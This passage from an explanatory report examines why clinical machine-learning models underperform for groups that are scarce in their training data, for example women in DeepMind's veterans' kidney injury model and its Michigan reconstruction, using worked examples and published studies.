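Here n_g is the number of training patients from the group and n is the total number. The constant σ² scales the part of the error that shrinks with more data from the group itself, and τ² scales the part that shrinks with more data from any group. The exponents p and q control how quickly these two parts shrink. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The values of σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups.

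Suppose that σ² and τ² are 2, p and q are 0.5, and δ is 0.10 for both men and women. A model trained on 10,000 patients, 625 of them women, then has an error of 2/25 + 2/100 + 0.10 = 20% for women and about 14% for men. Adding 1,875 more men to the training set would lower the women's error only to 19.8%, while adding 1,875 women would lower it to 15.8%. Because δ is 0.10, no amount of data would bring the error below 10%.

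Adding a patient to a group's training data reduces that group's error more when the group has fewer patients. If the constants are the same for every group, the training set that minimizes average error across the population therefore over-represents small groups. With the exponents above, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training set.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets. In one, a set of skin lesion images, data on younger patients did little to improve predictions for those aged 55 or over, but data on older patients improved predictions for younger ones. But the fitted constants were unstable. When the researchers used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to plan a training set of 40,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten attempts. The law is more useful for understanding why small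 groups do worse than for forecasting a particular model's error.

In these experiments, giving small groups more weight, the correction for covariate shift described earlier, helped most when a group was nearly absent. Even then, it helped less than improving the mix of training data.

### One rule for two groups

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital from a single blood test. On average, men stay 2 days plus 1 day for each unit of the test result, and women stay 2 days plus 2 days for each unit. The results are spread in the same way in both sexes, and the computer fits one straight line to everyone by minimising the average squared error. The slope of that line is the average of the two true slopes, weighted by each group's share:

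0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.06.

For a test result of 5, the model predicts 7.3 days. That is nearly right for men, who stay 7 days on average, but nearly five days too short for women, who stay 12. Moving the line towards the women would add more error among the men than it removed among the women.

Fitting the model to ten times as many patients in the same proportions would give the same line. With equal numbers of men and women, the slope would be 1.5 and the prediction 9.5 days, which is 2.5 days too long for men and 2.5 days too short for women. Balancing the data only divides the error more evenly. Removing the error would require a separate slope for each sex.

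Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that adding group membership as an input helps whenever patients with the same other inputs have different risks depending on their group. This was true in the earlier example, where the same blood test result meant a higher risk for women.

However, separating the groups leaves the model with fewer patients from whom to learn each group's rule. In preliminary tests, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that fitting a separate model for each group increased the errors for both.

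### A shortcut that works for the majority

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies a disease in the training data, such as the image annotations mentioned earlier. The best-known medical example involves pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on X-rays, and a model can learn to detect the tube. It will then be good at recognising pneumothorax in patients whose doctors have already diagnosed it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a model with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

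Training favours any shortcut that lowers the average error, even if it works only for the majority. Suppose 80% of men with a pneumothorax have a chest drain but only 30% of women do. If 94% of the cases in the training set are men, a model that looks for drains will find 77% of all cases, so the rule seems good.

In real data the differences are smaller. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) studied two public collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. Among NIH patients with a pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain. In CheXpert those shares were about equal, but among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. The models' AUC on CheXpert differed significantly between men and women, but not when the researchers chose test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes. Training the models on equal numbers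 of men and women had not prevented the shortcut.

### Differences in what doctors record

Suppose a disease develops in 20% of men and 20% of women, but doctors diagnose 90% of the men who have it and only 60% of the women. The records will show the disease in 18% of men and 12% of women, and a model trained on these records will predict an average risk of 12% for women. A test set from the same records is missing the same diagnoses, so the model will look well calibrated. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of error from the recorded data alone. Someone has to find out how the records went wrong, for example by re-examining a sample of women.

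The records can be wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, chest X-ray collections often get their diagnoses from software that reads radiologists' reports. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* how such software can mistake "no change from previous" for a healthy result, even if the previous X-ray showed disease.

Random errors in the inputs can harm a small group even when they are equally common in every group. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that such errors flatten the fitted line and so pull predictions towards the overall average, which is close to the majority's average. Suppose the quantity being predicted averages 10 for men and 20 for women, and imprecise measurement reduces the slope from 1 to 0.8. If 94% of the people are men, the overall average is 10.6. The average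 prediction is then 0.1 too high for men and 1.9 too low for women.

### One threshold for everyone

Error rates can also differ between groups when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose each patient has a risk of either 10% or 30%, and the hospital flags everyone above 20%. If half of the men are at the higher risk, 20% of men will have the outcome, and the hospital will have flagged 75% of those men. If a tenth of the women are at the higher risk, 12% of women will have the outcome, and the hospital will have flagged only 25% of those women. The hospital will also have flagged 8% of the women who never have the outcome, compared with 44% of such men.

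Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model usually has unequal error rates when an outcome is more common in one group. Lower sensitivity for women therefore does not by itself show that the training set had too few of them.

The mix of patients matters when developers use the data to choose the threshold. In a test of X-ray models described in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, researchers set each threshold to give a false alarm rate of 20% across all patients, then scored the models by sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. Compared with the average across groups, the score for identifying X-rays with no finding was 6.8–7.8% lower for women, and the score for detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients. These figures do not separate the effect of the threshold from other causes.

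A hospital can make sensitivity more equal by using a different threshold for each group, without retraining the model. That is not always desirable. If 20% is the risk at which closer monitoring does more good than harm, a lower threshold for women would mean monitoring some women who do not benefit.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues divide a group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make. The other two are defined by supposing that the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. Bias is the error due to the difference between the models' typical prediction and the best one, and variance is the error due to the scatter of individual models around their typical prediction.

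For squared errors, the three parts simply add up. Take the women with a blood test result of 5, who stay in hospital for 12 days on average. Suppose their stays vary with a standard deviation of 2 days, and the models' predictions average 7.3 days with a standard deviation of 1 day. The expected squared error is

2² + 4.7² + 1² = 4 + 22.1 + 1 = 27.1,

where the terms are noise, bias and variance. More patients in the same proportions would reduce only the last term. The sum is less simple for yes-or-no predictions, because random variation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

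The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias, and variance. The table applies this to the causes above. Chen and colleagues did not consider errors in the recorded outcomes, which their method treats as true.

| Cause of the errors | Main part of the error | Would more records from the group help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Variance | Yes | A simpler model |
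| One rule for two groups | Bias | Only if the model can fit the group's own rule | Group membership as an input |
| A shortcut | Bias | Only if the shortcut fails in the new records | Hiding the feature during training |
| Imprecise inputs | Noise and bias | Not much | More careful measurement |
| Missed diagnoses | None, since the method assumes the records are right | No | Checking the outcomes |
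| One threshold | Noise, if the predicted risks are correct | No | Better inputs or separate thresholds |

Chen and colleagues used US census data to test how much a larger training set helps a model predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced this gap by 40%, so variance was a large part of the problem. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was widest among managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that the inputs may predict managers' pay better for men, in which case recording more detail about each job would help.

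### Experiments that change the mix of patients

Researchers can measure the effect of a group's share directly by training the same model on sets that differ only in their make-up. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this for 14 chest diseases. They used the NIH X-rays to build training sets of 48,568 images, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images coming from women. They kept the number of images of each disease the same for both sexes, tested the models on men and women separately, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

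Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the smaller group made up 25% of the training set, the average AUC for that group was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set containing only that sex, so including more women did not detectably worsen predictions for men. The researchers found the same pattern in CheXpert and with two other types of neural network.

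Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with one image per patient, because some patients had more than 100. The share of women in the training set still mattered for some diseases, but it did not explain all the gaps. On the NIH images, models detected pneumothorax better in men even when every training patient was a woman. On CheXpert, they detected it better in women. A gap caused by anatomy should not reverse between datasets, and cropping out the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, did not close the gap. Olesen and colleagues later reported an uneven use of chest drains that is consistent with the reversal. In NIH, drains made more of the men's cases easy to detect, while in CheXpert they made men without a pneumothorax look as if they had one.

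Recent work on skin lesions confirms part of the 2020 finding. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models on seven mixes of men and women and tested them on equal numbers of each. A standard model did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training set. It did equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95%, and better on women only when the training set had no men. Men therefore needed less representation than women for the model to do equally well on both. The researchers ran each mix only five times and did no significance tests, so the exact cut-offs are uncertain.

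For age, however, the models did best on the youngest patients even when people aged 50 or under made up only 5% of the training set, which suggests that lesions are harder to classify in older people. Studies that do not vary the training data therefore call for caution. For example, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a model did worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented in its training data. The shortage may be the cause, but these patients' X-rays may also be harder to read.

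Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varying many groups' shares of the training data from 0% to 100% in 11 steps for models that classify images or text. For some groups the share made no difference. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when this round of training included none of them as when it included only them. At the other extreme, a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them. Neither a group's scarcity in earlier training data nor poor initial accuracy for that group consistently predicted how much it would gain from a larger share.

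The model's internal representation of the groups did predict the gain. Before it classifies an image, a neural network turns it into a list of numbers. If men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, what the model learns from men also applies to women. Alloula and colleagues found that the lists differed more between types of image than between demographic groups. Balancing the data by sex or race did little to improve two large X-ray models, while balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

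These results probably understate the effect of a real shortage. In the main experiments, the models had already learned from a random sample that included every group, and the researchers varied only a final round of training. When they trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large, though they still depended on how separately each model represented the groups.

Sometimes a model does detectably worse on a group only when its training set contains no one from that group. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* describes models that outline the prostate on a scan. Their accuracy differed significantly between Black and White patients only when the training set contained no Black patients. But the test used 32 matched pairs of patients, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

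### When more data makes predictions worse

A hospital with few women in its records might add records from other hospitals. This reduces variance but can increase bias, because the hospital's own patients may become a minority in the training set. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients whose stay rises by 2 days for each unit of a blood test. If it adds 9,000 patients from elsewhere whose stay rises by only 1 day per unit, the fitted slope falls from 2 to 1.1, and predictions for the hospital's own patients become much worse.

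Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this trade-off with models that predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. Adding one hospital's data to another's raised the AUC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another. They measured how similar hospitals were by training a separate model to tell their patients apart. For one hospital, training on only its own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

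Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. The similarity measure did, but only weakly. Matching hospitals on the share of women may therefore not be enough to find useful data.

Results for the worst-off group varied widely between hospitals. After the researchers added data from the three most similar hospitals, accuracy for that group rose from 58% to 83% at one hospital and fell from 75% to 50% at another. They think very small samples probably caused the fall.

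### When a small group loses nothing

A group's small share of the training data does not worsen predictions for it if group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model treats it as irrelevant. In the scaling law, σ² is then zero and only the total number of patients matters. With the other constants from the earlier example, the error would be 12% for both men and women, even with only 625 women among 10,000 patients.

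A group that makes up a small share of a training set can still have many examples in it. If the training set in that example had a million patients and 6% were women, the error would be 11.0% for women and 10.4% for men. Raumanns and colleagues describe a commercial skin cancer model that was trained mostly on data from men but showed no significant difference in performance between the sexes on a balanced test set. They suggest that the size of the training set made up for the imbalance.

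Finally, the outcome may be easier to predict in the small group. When Chen and colleagues used clinical notes to predict deaths in intensive care, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while White patients made up 70.8%.

A model can perform worse for one underrepresented group but not for another. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* describes a model trained on records with more men than women and more White than Black patients. Its AUC was lower for Black patients (0.870) than for White patients (0.901), but slightly higher for women (0.900) than for men (0.892).

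## What happened when a kidney injury model trained on male veterans was tested on women?

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often affects people already in hospital for another reason. Doctors recognise it by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, but by then the damage has begun. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better*, cite a review that concluded that automatic alerts about this rise reduced neither deaths nor dialysis. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the injury before creatinine rises.

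### A model built on veterans' records

In July 2019, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Alphabet, published a kidney injury model that outperformed all earlier ones. They worked with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, and used the records of 703,782 VA patients. About 45,000 of these patients (6.38%) were women. Both the training set and the test set came from these records.

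Every six hours, the model estimated the risk that a patient would develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.921. With a threshold that produced two false alerts for every correct one, it predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis.

The DeepMind team reported that the model performed worse for women. According to Cao's doctoral dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024), the model predicted 44.8% of kidney injury episodes in women and 56.0% in men. The headline figure of 55.8% does not show this gap because it is only 0.2 points below the figure for men. In a later study at the University of Michigan, women had 43% of the kidney injuries. With that share, the same two rates would give an overall sensitivity of 51%.

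Part of the gap may have come from using the same threshold for both sexes, since women veterans develop acute kidney injury less often than men.

### Reception and use

DeepMind and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) both cited the dialysis figure when they announced the model. Suleyman and King (2019), in *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness*, called it DeepMind's biggest breakthrough in healthcare research and wrote that it had predicted the illness in nine out of ten patients who went on to need dialysis. The VA reported that it identified over 90% of the most severe cases. Neither announcement mentioned the share of women in the data or the model's lower sensitivity for them. Suleyman and King also reported that Streams, a phone app, had helped a London hospital cut the share of cases it missed from 12.4% to 3.3%. Streams did not use AI, but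 a hurried reader could easily have credited the model with the improvement.

Some journalists noticed the shortage of women. Fortune (2019) reported that only about 6% of the records came from women and that the model did worse for them "as a result". The DeepMind team had shown that it did worse but had not established why. In Scientific American's *AI Can Predict Kidney Failure Days in Advance*, Joseph Vassalotti of the National Kidney Foundation called the study promising but listed the small number of women and the false alerts as concerns. Vassalotti also doubted that the model would work in a typical hospital, where records are less detailed than the VA's. Dominic King of DeepMind replied that about half of the false alerts either came more than 48 hours before a real injury or followed one that had just happened.

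The VA planned to explore clinical use of the model at its Palo Alto hospitals, and Fortune reported that DeepMind was talking to regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration. But in December 2022, VA hospitals were still not using the model. The VA said at the time that it was "continuing to study various approaches" before deciding whether any of the models suited a particular use, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. The VA did not name an obstacle, so its statement is not evidence that the results for women kept the model out of use. Cao treats the case as an example of the "AI chasm", the difficulty of getting high-scoring models into everyday care.

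### Rebuilding the model at Michigan

DeepMind did not release its model, so outsiders could not test it on other patients. A Michigan team, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), built an approximate copy for *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. The VA's computers lacked the graphics processors needed to train a neural network efficiently, so the team copied a simpler model of gradient-boosted decision trees that DeepMind had also tried. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions about the inputs, such as whether creatinine is above a certain level. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The team's model had 160 trees.

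The model tested was an inexact reconstruction of DeepMind's. The team used 1,467 inputs where DeepMind had used 3,599, and left out diagnosis codes, which had been important in DeepMind's model. Among veterans, the reconstruction had an AUC of 0.820 for any acute kidney injury, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's own tree model and 0.921 for its neural network. The reconstruction's results for women are a reason to suspect that DeepMind's model has a similar weakness, but they do not measure it. Fierce Biotech nevertheless reported them as results for DeepMind's AI.

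The VA data covered 278,813 patients at 118 hospitals and included each patient's first stay between October 2016 and September 2017. The team trained the model on 64% of these patients, used 16% to decide when to stop adding trees, and kept 20% for testing. They also collected data on 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan from 2016 to 2020, about half of them by women. They set aside 60% of these stays for testing and the rest for updating the model. The Michigan patients were 57 years old on average, compared with 69 at the VA.

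The researchers defined the severity of an injury by how far creatinine rose above the patient's usual level:

- stage 1: a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the usual level, but to less than double
- stage 2: a rise to two to three times the usual level
- stage 3: a rise to more than three times the usual level, or to 4.0 mg/dL or more
- stage 3D: a need for dialysis.

For every six-hour window in the first week of a stay, the model gave a probability for each of five outcomes (no injury or one of the four stages) in the next 48 hours. To calculate the AUC for a stage, the team used only windows in which the patient had not yet reached that stage. They also calculated a multiclass score by measuring how well the model distinguished between the outcomes in each of the ten possible pairs, then averaging the results.

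### Results for women and men

The table shows the reconstruction's AUC on the two test sets.

| Outcome in the next 48 hours | Veterans, all | Veterans, women | Veterans, men | Michigan, all | Michigan, women | Michigan, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.834 | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.798 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
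| Dialysis | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| Multiclass score | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.868 |

The largest gap was for injuries of stage 3 or worse among veterans, where the AUC was 0.711 for women and 0.839 for men. The 95% confidence interval is wider for women (0.652 to 0.770) than for men (0.830 to 0.849) because few women veterans had an injury this severe. At Michigan, the gap at this stage was half as large, and the model did about equally well for both sexes on any-stage injury.

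The team did not see comparable differences between racial groups. Cao suggests this may be because Black patients were relatively well represented, making up 20% of the VA cohort. Performance also varied widely between VA hospitals, with AUCs for any-stage injury ranging from 0.615 to 0.985. Some of that variation must be due to chance, since the average hospital contributed fewer than 500 test patients.

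### How the headline decides the verdict

Whether this model seems to work outside the VA depends on which injury severity is reported. For any-stage injury, the AUC rose from 0.820 among veterans to 0.847 at Michigan, where it was slightly higher for women than for men. That result alone would support the claim that a model trained almost entirely on men performed even better on a population that was half women. For injuries of stage 2 or worse, the AUC fell from 0.774 to 0.655, which suggests that the model performs worse outside the VA, but by almost the same amount for women and men. Only the results for stage 3 or worse show a clear disadvantage for women at both sites.

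The multiclass score makes the model look best on veterans, but it is the least informative about women. It includes windows in which the patient already had an injury, and the patient's current stage is one of the model's inputs. Someone who has a stage 3 injury now will often still have one tomorrow, so these windows are probably much easier to classify. They are also very common. Among the veterans' windows followed by some stage of injury, only about one in eight came from a patient who had not had an injury before. A doctor who wants an early warning needs to know how the model performs on that one-eighth.

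Because mild injuries greatly outnumber severe ones, the AUC for any stage can hide poor performance on severe injuries, just as an average over men and women can hide poor performance on women. In the whole VA cohort, 890 women developed an injury of some stage, but only 94 reached stage 3 or worse. A model could rank those 94 badly and still have a respectable AUC for any stage.

A high AUC, even for the right outcome, doesn't show how many false alerts staff would receive. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, a 2026 study of other kidney models, the model with the highest AUC had the worst alert burden.

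DOTmed, a medical equipment site, wrongly reported that the model was accurate in 84% of men and 71% of women at stage 3. Those figures are AUCs, not the share of patients for whom the model is right. DOTmed also quoted Jie Cao, the study's lead author, as saying that with this problem "half the population won't benefit". That claim goes beyond the results, because an AUC of 0.711 is well above chance and, for any-stage injury, the model ranked women at Michigan as accurately as it ranked men.

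### Predicted risks that were too high for women

The team measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten groups from lowest to highest risk. In each group, they took the difference between the average predicted risk and the observed rate, ignoring its sign. They then averaged these differences, weighting each group by its number of predictions:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) × |observed rate_m − predicted risk_m|,

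where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. The errors look tiny, at well under one percentage point, but the outcomes are also rare in any 48-hour period. The table gives both.

| Test patients | Rate of any-stage injury | Calibration error (points) | Rate of stage 3 or worse | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women veterans | 2.00% | 0.43 | 0.21% | 0.10 |
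| Men veterans | 3.62% | 0.21 | 0.22% | 0.02 |
| Michigan women | 3.18% | 0.67 | 0.32% | 0.16 |
| Michigan men | 4.34% | 0.64 | 0.46% | 0.10 |

For injuries of stage 3 or worse, the average error for women was about half of the actual rate at both sites. For men, it was about a tenth of the actual rate at the VA and a fifth at Michigan.

The reconstructed model overestimated women veterans' risk of any-stage injury. At Michigan it overestimated everyone's risk at every stage, and women's more than men's. Overestimating risk puts more women above any given alert threshold, which should raise sensitivity and produce more false alerts. The reconstruction's calibration therefore does not explain why DeepMind's model was less sensitive for women, although Cao suggests that the two findings could fit together.

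### Ten more trees

The Michigan team reasoned that if the model did worse for women because its training data included so few severe injuries in women, further training on a balanced population should help. They kept the original 160 trees and continued training on 33,077 Michigan stays, half of them by women. This added ten trees before further trees no longer brought a worthwhile gain. The table shows the AUC before and after this update.

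| Outcome | Michigan, women | Michigan, men | Veterans, women | Veterans, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage | 0.848 → 0.854 | 0.844 → 0.849 | 0.794 → 0.789 | 0.819 → 0.818 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.650 → 0.814 | 0.662 → 0.824 | 0.764 → 0.743 | 0.775 → 0.760 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.763 → 0.855 | 0.827 → 0.886 | 0.711 → 0.691 | 0.839 → 0.828 |
| Dialysis | 0.956 → 0.940 | 0.955 → 0.930 | 0.893 → 0.893 | 0.954 → 0.939 |

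At Michigan, the update cut the gap for stage 3 or worse from 6.4 points to 3.0 and greatly improved predictions of stage 2 or worse for both sexes, but it made predictions of dialysis worse. The calibration error for stage 3 or worse fell from 0.10 to 0.05 points for men, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 for women.

Among veterans, the gap at stage 3 or worse grew from 12.8 points to 13.8. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* quotes Cao as saying that this "surprised us to some extent". The figures for women are too uncertain for a one-point change to show that the update widened the gap, so the safer reading is that the ten trees did not narrow it.

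This kind of update is useful for a hospital adapting a model trained elsewhere. Michigan got a much better model for its own patients without building one from scratch, and for kidney injury of stage 3 or worse, the model improved more for women than for men. But the VA could not have used the updated model to serve its female patients better.

### Comparing similar women at the two sites

The update might have failed among women veterans because they differed from the women at Michigan. The veterans were older (58 on average versus 55) and less likely to be white (59% versus 81%). They were also much less likely to have heart failure (6.5% versus 23.2%) and somewhat less likely to have severe chronic kidney disease (2.0% versus 3.1%).

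To test this explanation, the team resampled the women in the Michigan test set until they had 3,119 stays that matched women veterans in average age and in the proportions who were white, had heart failure and had severe kidney disease. The updated model did better on the matched women than on women veterans, which suggests that these four characteristics were not the reason for the poor results. For stage 3 or worse, its AUC was 0.856 for the matched women, 0.855 for all women in the Michigan test set and 0.691 for women veterans.

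Cao concludes that the gap is not simply due to a small sample, and considers differences in medical practice at the VA a more likely cause than patient characteristics. The model's inputs include how many times staff took each measurement in each six-hour window, so it could have less information about women if VA staff test their blood less often than men's. This is plausible, but the team did not report how often staff tested women and men, so there is no direct evidence for it.

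The matching gives this argument little support because it equalised only four characteristics, and only on average. The matched women's ages varied more than those of women veterans, and the two groups may still have differed in why they were in hospital, what operations they had or which drugs they took. The team could not pair individual patients because security rules kept the two datasets on separate computer systems.

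The team also ran the comparison with the updated model, which had trained on Michigan patients. A model adapted to one hospital's patients, tests and routines should do better there, including on a subset chosen to resemble veterans. Before the update, the AUC for stage 3 or worse was 0.763 for women at Michigan and 0.711 for women veterans. Because 0.763 lies within the confidence interval for women veterans, the original model's results are compatible with no difference between women at the two sites. Most of the later difference appeared because the update improved the model's performance for women at Michigan but not for women veterans.

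Cao told the university, more cautiously, that patient characteristics were not "the only reason" for the gap. The university, in its own account, ruled out both patient characteristics and a small sample as explanations.

### Could too few women still be the cause?

Only 94 women in the VA cohort had an injury of stage 3 or worse. The training set contained 64% of patients and the test set 20%, so about 60 of these women would have been available for training and about 20 for testing. The AUC of 0.711 for women veterans therefore depends on about 20 severe cases.

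The published confidence interval makes this figure look more certain than it is. The calculation treats each six-hour window as a separate case, and 88 windows in the test set came before a severe injury in a woman. But one woman can contribute up to eight windows before a single injury, and her blood results are usually similar from one window to the next. Across the whole cohort, each woman with a severe injury contributed an average of 4.3 windows. In the extreme case, where all of a woman's windows carry the same information, the interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 0.59 to 0.83, and would nearly reach the men's AUC of 0.839. A real gap is still more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain. Cao acknowledges that the small number of severe injuries in the test set may have distorted the result.

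The gap at Michigan is much better established. About 700 stays by women in that test set involved an injury of stage 3 or worse. Even at twice their published width, the intervals would run from about 0.74 to 0.78 for women and from 0.81 to 0.84 for men. So a model trained on veterans ranked women's risk of severe injury less well than men's. This is the study's firmest finding, though it does not identify the cause.

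The argument that a shortage of data was not the problem relies on the update, which added thousands of women from Michigan but none from the VA. If severe injuries among women veterans follow somewhat different patterns, because of their health or their care, the model needed data from more women veterans to learn those patterns. Data from another hospital can make predictions worse for the original patients, and the update lowered the AUC for men veterans from 0.839 to 0.828. The update's failure at the VA shows that adding women from elsewhere was not enough, but training on 600 severe cases among women veterans might still have worked better than training on 60.

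The success at Michigan also does not prove that a shortage of women was the problem there. The ten trees were trained on data that was new in two ways, because it included more women and came from Michigan. The team could have separated these effects by training another ten trees on Michigan men only. If that update had narrowed the gap just as much, the benefit would have come from adapting to the hospital, and adding women would have made little difference.

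The definition of the outcome could also explain part of the gap. A patient whose usual creatinine is 3.5 mg/dL reaches stage 3 after a rise of 0.5, whereas one whose usual level is 0.8 has to go above 2.4. Injuries may be easier to predict in patients whose usual creatinine is high, and severe chronic kidney disease was less common among women veterans than among veterans in general. However, the matched women at Michigan had kidney disease about as rarely as the women veterans, and the updated model still did well on them, which counts against this explanation. The team did not compare women and men with the same usual creatinine, which would be a more direct test.

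Cao and colleagues are therefore right that their results do not show that a shortage of women is the whole explanation, but they have not ruled it out. The VA has the data for a stronger test. The Michigan team used one year of admissions, while DeepMind's records covered about five, so several hundred women with severe injuries should be available. Researchers could train the model on increasing numbers of these women while keeping the men the same, and check whether the women's AUC keeps rising. They could also rotate the patients through training and testing so that every woman is tested once by a model that was not trained on her records. With only the 94 women from the original year, this rotation would make the confidence interval about half as wide.

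## How often do other clinical prediction models fail for particular groups of patients?

Researchers reported the veterans' kidney injury model's results separately for each sex, so outsiders can see that it did worse for women. Most studies of clinical models don't break down their results this way, so nobody knows what share of these models fail for some group of patients. The published cases range from large failures to models that work slightly better for disadvantaged patients.

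### How many studies report results by group

The largest recent count, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), examined 545 studies that tested 252 radiology software products hospitals can already buy. Of these studies, 392 broke down the test patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of all 545) also reported how well the product worked for each group. Among studies that did not involve sex-specific organs such as the prostate, 366 recorded the patients' sex, and 59 of those gave separate results for men and women. Eight studies gave separate results for racial or ethnic groups. Recent studies were not detectably better than older ones at reporting results by group.

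Reviews of other fields found even less checking for differences between groups. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 8 of 121 studies reported results by group or took steps to reduce bias. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025) found that none of 35 studies systematically checked whether a model's errors fell unequally across groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers on heart disease and covid-19. Comparing AUCs by sex or race was "somewhat common", but none of the papers used a formal fairness measure, such as the difference in sensitivity between groups.

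Regulators' documents do not show how often models fail for particular groups either. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan and found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 43.5% of the public summaries gave the patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. These percentages measure how many summaries described the patients in the data, not how many reported the device's performance for each group.

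Without results by group, an overall score sets only wide limits on how well a product works for any one group. Walston and colleagues calculate that a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity as low as 66% for women, who made up 47% of its test patients, and as low as zero for a group that made up 14%.

Many test sets are also too small to show whether a model works less well for one group than another. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 139 patients with the disease in each group. If one patient in ten has the disease, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues checked may be too small to compare the sexes.

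### Why three-quarters is not the failure rate

Michael Colacci and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that tested clinical models for bias. Nearly three-quarters of the studies found some, mostly against disadvantaged groups, according to *Unequal outcomes*, a news article from SRI, a research institute at the University of Toronto.

That figure would be the failure rate of clinical models only if researchers chose which models to test, and which results to publish, without regard to whether the models failed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious gap between groups. If researchers publish results by group for half of those 200 and for a tenth of the other 800, 100 of the 180 models with published results (56%) will have a gap, compared with 20% of all the models. Selective publication can also make gaps look too rare, because a company that finds an embarrassing gap may leave it out.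 If results appear for a tenth of the models with a gap and half of the others, readers will see a gap in 20 of 420, or 5%.

Chance also adds to the count of apparent failures. A researcher who makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap in a model that has none.

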